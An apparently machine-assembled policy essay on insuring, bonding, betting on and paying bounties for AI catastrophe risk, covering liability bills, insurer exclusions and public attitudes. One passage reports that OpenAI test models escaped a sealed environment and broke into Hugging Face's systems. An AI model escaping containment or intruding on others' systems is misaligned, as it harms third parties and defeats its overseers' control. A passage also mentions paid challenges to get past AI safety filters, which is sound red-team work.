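| Attack | Yes | Blocked | Bets on how governments or companies respond |
| Accident | Probably not, if the wording excludes attacks | Allowed | Vague wording, loss indexes, and crimes that no person intended |
| Report | No | Allowed, unless it is too easy to manipulate | Staff who can decide whether to report |

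The CFTC could add AI accidents to its list as a "similar activity", but it would have to make another rule. It would also need to explain why accidents resemble terrorism when contracts on natural disasters already trade. The rule does not cover ordinary insurance policies or catastrophe bonds, because other laws govern them.

### Why only one became respectable

People came to accept life insurance, which pays a family for a loss it has suffered, but betting on a stranger's death did not become respectable with time. British law separated insurance from gambling long before life insurance became common among the middle class. Insurers could then tell nervous customers that they sold policies only to people who would be worse off if the insured person died, although investors later found ways around this.

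Acceptance of event contracts has also split, but by subject instead of by buyer. The CFTC blocked election contracts as recently as 2023 but now says that its rule does not cover them. Sports contracts reached about $6 billion in December 2025, according to Gayed. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, told the CFTC that bets on elections and geopolitical events are against the public interest, and several states are fighting sports contracts in court. Still, election and sports markets went from prohibition to mass use in a few years, while the CFTC has become more certain since June that it will block bets on war and assassination.

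War bets attract plenty of customers, so customer numbers cannot explain this difference, but customers' needs may explain part of it. A widow without insurance could lose her home, while most people who bet on air strikes would lose only some entertainment if the market closed. The other part is that someone who bets on an assassination gains from a killing without having suffered a loss, the feature that raised blame most in the experiments by Inbar and colleagues. Opinion could still change, because only 23 years have passed since the Pentagon's exchange, and American life insurance took longer than that to win general approval. But nothing that made life insurance acceptable has yet happened to bets on killing.

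A contract's legality depends on who buys it under the 1774 Act, but on which event it names under the American rule. A power company therefore cannot use a registered American exchange to hedge directly against a terrorist attack on its grid, although it has a genuine interest and can buy insurance. A stranger with nothing to lose could bet on an AI accident that blacks out the same grid, and could legally profit even if thousands of people died in the blackout. Parliament set out to prevent this kind of profit in 1774.

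## Where AI differs, and how markets in AI risk have been received

Most evidence of how people react to a price on catastrophic risk comes from terrorism, pandemics and nuclear power. AI differs from these in who creates the danger, how large the losses could be, who knows about the risk in advance and what else investors would lose in a disaster. Each difference could change how people react, though not always for the worse.

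### The company that creates the danger

The owner of a Manhattan office tower does not cause a terrorist attack, so terrorism insurance looks like help for a victim. An AI developer, by contrast, creates the danger and earns money from it. A supporter of liability law, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that developers and their customers get most of the benefit of more capable AI, while people who have no choice bear most of the risk.

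AI companies profit from the risk they create, which should strengthen the objection that payment buys permission, especially against insurance with a liability cap. People accept a government backstop that protects landlords, but they could see one that protects the company at fault as a gift. Nuclear power is the closer comparison because reactor owners also profit from the risk they create, and critics attacked their liability limit as a subsidy.

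However, reactor owners don't usually tell the public that their product might end in disaster. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). A homeowner who gave those odds of a fire would struggle to find an insurer, and the neighbours would ask why he kept taking the risk. Amodei was talking about AI as a whole, not Anthropic's own systems, but a critic could easily quote his figure alongside the company's premium.

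Insurance looks better when it clearly pays someone the developer has harmed. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Hugging Face had little leverage because it had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed. Compulsory insurance that paid victims in that position would be hard to describe as a favour to OpenAI.

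The developer's responsibility should make bounties more acceptable, since the company is paying to find its own mistakes. It makes little difference to wagers, because someone who bets on a disaster gains from the deaths whether terrorists or a careless company caused them.

### Losses that no fund could cover

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer and exceed the limit of any plausible insurance policy. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. If that policy applied and the families shared the money equally, they would receive $300 for each death.

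A payment that small might offend people more than no payment at all. Sponsors who sell insurance or bonds as protection against the worst AI disasters therefore risk angering the public when people calculate how little they would receive. They would do better to promise compensation for survivable accidents and prevention for the rest. Bounties avoid the problem because they pay for prevention.

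The size of the danger could also make people more tolerant of a market in AI risk, as the promise of more transplants did for some opponents of paying kidney donors. But people would have to believe that the market would prevent deaths.

Bets on extinction are less offensive than bets on smaller disasters, because nobody would be alive to enjoy the winnings. In 2017 Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity, made a real bet in which Caplan, the optimist, paid $100 up front. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survives to 2030. Participants in experiments by Inbar and colleagues blamed people for wanting a disaster, and it would be hard to accuse either man of that.

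### What staff know and what investors would lose

Few people know in advance about a terrorist attack, and most of them are terrorists or government officials. Thousands of people work at AI companies, and many could learn about a dangerous flaw before the public does. The objection that an insider could bet on a flaw instead of reporting it is therefore stronger for AI, and so is the case for bounties. For insurance, inside knowledge is mainly a commercial problem, because the developers that know their systems are dangerous have the most reason to buy cover and the insurer may not be able to identify them.

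The proposal for AI catastrophe bonds in AI Frontiers treats the likely fall in AI shares after a disaster as a drawback for buyers, but that fall should make ordinary bondholders less offensive to the public. Suppose a pension fund owns $10 million of the bonds and $200 million of AI shares. A disaster that wiped out the bonds and halved the share price would cost it $110 million, so nobody could plausibly accuse it of hoping for one. The accusation would be plausible only against investors who had bet heavily against AI shares, though a single hedge fund with that position could be enough to cause a scandal.

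### Insurers back away

Since 2025, objections to pricing AI risk have included disgust at people who gain from harm, worry that putting a price on the risk gives permission to take it, resentment of a subsidy, and doubt that anyone can insure the risk at all. Insurers have pressed the last objection hardest.

In April 2026, the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from business policies. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that filed for such exclusions. W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, proposed wording that would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer could lose its cover because a plaintiff mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

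The insurance broker Aon compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business insurance, a total of 112 combinations. Insurers offered cover for 13, limited cover for nine, and excluded the other 90. But AIG, one of the largest American insurers, secured permission to exclude AI and said it had no plans to do so.

The insurers' reasons are practical. Known losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot misled a passenger, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors over copyright. Insurers can learn little from an average across such a range. One fault could also cause many losses. According to the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. An Aon executive told the *Financial Times* that insurers couldn't afford a mistake by one AI company that led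 to 1,000 or 10,000 claims.

A few specialists have started to sell AI cover, but the amounts are small:

| Policy or claim | Amount |
|---|---|
| Most that Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, offers one customer | $25 million |
| Most that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers one customer | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks | Up to $300 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement, paid from its own funds | $1.5 billion |
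| Least that Trout would require of leading developers | About $2 billion |

In a survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries, more than 90% wanted cover for AI threats, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Businesses showed no such interest in pandemic cover before 2020. But the survey respondents did not have to buy the cover, and they were probably thinking of faulty chatbots rather than catastrophes.

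Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who study insurance law, argued in May 2026 that fears about the insurability of AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They expect a market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. They may be right about everyday errors, for which insurers will soon have plenty of claims to study, but insurers will learn little from those claims about disasters that have never happened.

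Critics raise the subsidy objection when anyone suggests that the government cover the largest losses. Trout and colleagues favour some government involvement, but they warn that the terrorism program is in practice a subsidy. CSIS therefore prefers something closer to the nuclear scheme, with about $500 million of private insurance, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and public money only after that. This would still face the objection, since critics have called the nuclear scheme a subsidy for decades.

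### Who should pay for a disaster

Supporters of compulsory insurance include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who wants governments to copy the approach used for nuclear power. CSIS doubts that this approach would transfer easily, because the United States has about a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. This objection is weaker if the law covers only the few developers of the most advanced models.

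American legislators have focused more on liability than on insurance. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had failed to take reasonable care. The law he signed a year later concentrates on reporting. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that it caps its own penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. In a billion-dollar disaster, that is at most 0.1% of the damage. Developers could easily come to treat such a small penalty as a price, as parents did with the late fee in Haifa, although victims can still sue under ordinary law.

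Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. If nobody can successfully sue a developer, its insurer expects to pay nothing and has no reason to demand precautions, even if the developer is required to buy insurance.

Some states would reduce developers' liability in return for independent checks. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that lets the state license up to five organisations to verify AI systems. A company that passes can use the result as evidence in court. A bill in Ohio would go further by having courts presume that a verified developer is not liable, unless the victim has clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as lying to the verifier. Weil opposes letting developers choose their own auditors because he thinks companies could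 buy permission cheaply. He compares it to banks shopping for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the states would license the verifiers and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. That removes one conflict of interest, but a verifier that fails a customer still risks losing the fee. CSIS's report was sponsored by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea.

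The clearest example of the permission objection came from Illinois. In April 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI supported a bill to protect developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill, and one of its officials called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Under such a law, a careless developer could avoid liability for a catastrophe by publishing safety reports, and people could object to that without finding insurance repugnant.

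### What polls show about liability

The polls on California's vetoed bill show how much the wording matters. Both of these date from 2024:

| Sponsor | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation | The bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions | 70% | 13% |
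| California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill | The bill would create a new state agency, and small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines | 28% | 46% |

Each sponsor got the answer it wanted, one by mentioning catastrophe and the other by mentioning small startups. The Secure AI Project, which opposed the Illinois liability bill, told *Wired* that 90% of the Illinois residents it polled were against exempting AI companies from liability. That question also favored one answer, since few people want to exempt any industry from the consequences of its mistakes.

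These questions are about whether developers should pay, not whether they should be able to insure against the cost. Someone who wants OpenAI to pay for a disaster might be annoyed that an insurance policy would cover it. Support for liability is therefore weak evidence of support for insurance, and no evidence about views on bonds or wagers.

### Rewards for flaws and bets on secrets

AI companies already pay outsiders to attack their safeguards. In February 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to get past filters meant to stop its model from answering eight questions about chemical weapons. Four people succeeded, and the company paid them $55,000 in total. That July, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could find a single prompt that made its new agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Participants needed OpenAI's approval and had to sign a confidentiality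 agreement.

Software companies have paid for reports of security flaws since the 1990s, so rewards for finding flaws in AI models are familiar. The obvious complaint is that the companies have too much control. If a researcher finds a serious flaw and the agreement forbids publishing it, the public may never learn that the model was dangerous. Designers can fix this by having an independent body set the terms.

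Proposals to pay whistleblowers are less advanced. In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would protect AI workers who report dangers and give double back pay to those whose employers retaliate, but it would not reward the report itself. A bill from Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner would give people who report the smuggling of advanced AI chips 10% to 30% of the resulting fine. If passed, the second bill would give Congress a working model for rewards in AI safety, though smuggling is easier to prove than a company's failure to take precautions.

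Event contracts on AI mostly concern products, such as which company will have the highest-rated model or when a new one will launch. Insiders have already bet on them. OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential information to bet on Polymarket and similar exchanges, according to a *Wired* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. *Wired* described 77 suspicious positions held by 60 accounts. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a web browser, 13 new accounts bet about $309,000 on the right outcome.

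Prosecutors have also charged a Google security engineer with making more than $1 million by betting on what people were searching for, as ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026) reports. In September, he asked a court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

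People object to both cases as cheating rather than as disgusting, because an early browser launch doesn't kill anyone. But the OpenAI case shows that the engineer who bets on a flaw is a realistic danger, since at least one person at a leading AI company risked a well-paid job to bet on its secrets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* adds that prediction markets have courted people with inside information because their bets make prices more accurate. An exchange that courted insiders to bet on AI accidents would be paying people to keep quiet about those accidents.

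### A lawsuit against the activity itself

Some critics oppose putting any price on AI risk. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Swenson reports that the complaint relies on a California law against unfair competition and accuses the companies of endangering public health. It lists five practices as unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and trying to create superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ruled on the complaint when that report appeared on 13 November.

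The plaintiffs want a court to order the companies to stop, so no premium would satisfy them. They believe the companies might kill everyone, including the plaintiffs, and they say the danger has already forced them to divert money from other work. Their objection is therefore not repugnance in Roth's sense.

The campaigners behind California's 1976 ballot measure proposed conditions under which the nuclear industry could continue, but the 2026 plaintiffs ask for a halt. Someone who shares the plaintiffs' view could see compulsory insurance as permission to continue something that should be illegal. If that view spread, the strongest opposition to compulsory insurance would come from people who object to the activity being insured rather than to insurance itself.

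### Would insurance make AI safer?

Insurance could be acceptable to everyone and still not reduce the risk. Schwarcz and Wolff expect this because of what happened with cyber insurance. Most companies did not have to report attacks, so insurers had little data. They failed to foresee a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They also found it hard to judge a customer's security. Most relied on questionnaires and based premiums on revenue or industry.

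A premium based on revenue gives a developer no reason to be careful. If an insurer charges 0.2% of revenue, a developer with $20 billion of revenue pays $40 million whether or not it spends $5 million on a precaution.

Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers never learned which safeguards worked best, partly because the lawyers they hired after an attack did not always want the details on record. Without that knowledge, an insurer can save money more reliably by protecting its customers from lawsuits than by preventing attacks. Insurers also reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped fund more ransomware.

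Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. Nervous insurers helped make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, a standard precaution. Both accounts can be true, because multi-factor authentication is cheap and an insurer can easily ask whether a customer uses it. An insurer can't use a questionnaire to find out whether an AI model would deceive its developers.

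Trout, who works for one of the new AI insurers, accepts that pricing each developer's risk will be difficult, but replies that insurers can refuse to cover a developer that lacks a particular safeguard even if they can't calculate how much the safeguard is worth. Trout adds that a premium based on revenue discourages expansion. If the developer in the example grew from $20 billion to $30 billion of revenue, its premium would rise from $40 million to $60 million. But such a premium discourages safe uses of AI as much as dangerous ones. Trout also points out that a government agency would know just as little about the risk. An agency could, however, forbid a dangerous model without pricing it.

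Trout's most important reply is that the result depends on the kind of insurance a law requires. A law that required about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, and allowed exclusions, would achieve little. The largest companies would insure themselves, and insurers would wait for claims before studying the risk. Trout would instead make a few leading developers buy about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes from a financially strong insurer. Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of such cover might cost 6–10% of the limit each year, so a $300 million policy might cost $18–30 million a year. Trout expects few insurers to sell much more than $500 million, so the developers would have to form a mutual, or the government could force insurers to share the risk.

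Nuclear insurance gives this argument some support. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US reactors, employs engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. But its engineers know what a well-run reactor looks like, while researchers do not yet agree on how to make an advanced AI system safe. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, use the older example of Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, where fire insurance rewarded safer buildings. But fires were common there and inspectors could see what a house was made of, so the risk was easier to assess than that of an AI catastrophe.

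Among supporters, Trout and colleagues would make up for the missing claims data by basing premiums partly on how AI systems perform in tests. They note that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, growing roughly eightfold in a year, so past claims would soon be out of date anyway. However, a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which CSIS cites, found that insurers could not properly evaluate the most advanced models, because developers had restricted access to some of them and others had reached the top scores on public tests.

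The other idea is to copy the exercise in which insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks for the US Treasury. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe the 2026 scenario, in which a hijacked cargo plane explodes over data centres in Virginia and a cyberattack hits a cloud computing company. The whole terrorism program costs the government only $4–7 million a year to run. In another scenario, an attack on nuclear plants caused estimated losses of more than $240 billion, well above the $100 billion at which the program stops paying. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, which would make losses much harder to estimate.

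These exercises would help insurers prepare for a disaster, but the dispute is about whether insurers can tell a careful developer from a careless one beforehand. Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger case against broad policies sold to thousands of businesses, which would resemble cyber insurance. Trout's narrower design avoids several of cyber insurance's faults, but nobody has tried it on AI. Both sides want companies to report AI incidents, and a few years of reports would be better evidence than the analogy with cyberattacks.

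### Accepted or merely unnoticed

None of the critics of AI insurance discussed here calls it immoral to insure an AI catastrophe or to earn a return on that risk. They say that insurers can't price it, that developers would get permission too cheaply, or that taxpayers would subsidise the industry. CSIS comes closest to a moral objection: it is uncomfortable that private insurers could set public safety standards without answering to voters. This concern resembles Elizabeth Anderson's argument about who should decide how much safety people get.

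Obscurity could largely explain why these critics did not express disgust. CSIS says the approval of AI exclusions got only a fraction of the attention that AI legislation did, although it may matter more to most businesses. Catastrophe bonds for AI were still only a proposal in 2026, so critics had no investors to single out and no interest payments to compare with victims' losses. Polymarket's nuclear contract had been open for months before the company advertised it and the outcry began. The absence of disgust is therefore weak evidence that the public would accept AI insurance or bonds after a disaster.

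The Illinois liability bill is a better test, because it attracted national coverage and concerned mass death. Its opponents complained that developers would escape the consequences of their conduct. This suggests that publicity alone doesn't shift the argument from who pays for AI disasters to who profits from them. But under the bill nobody stood to collect money when people died, so it can't show how the public would react to someone who did.
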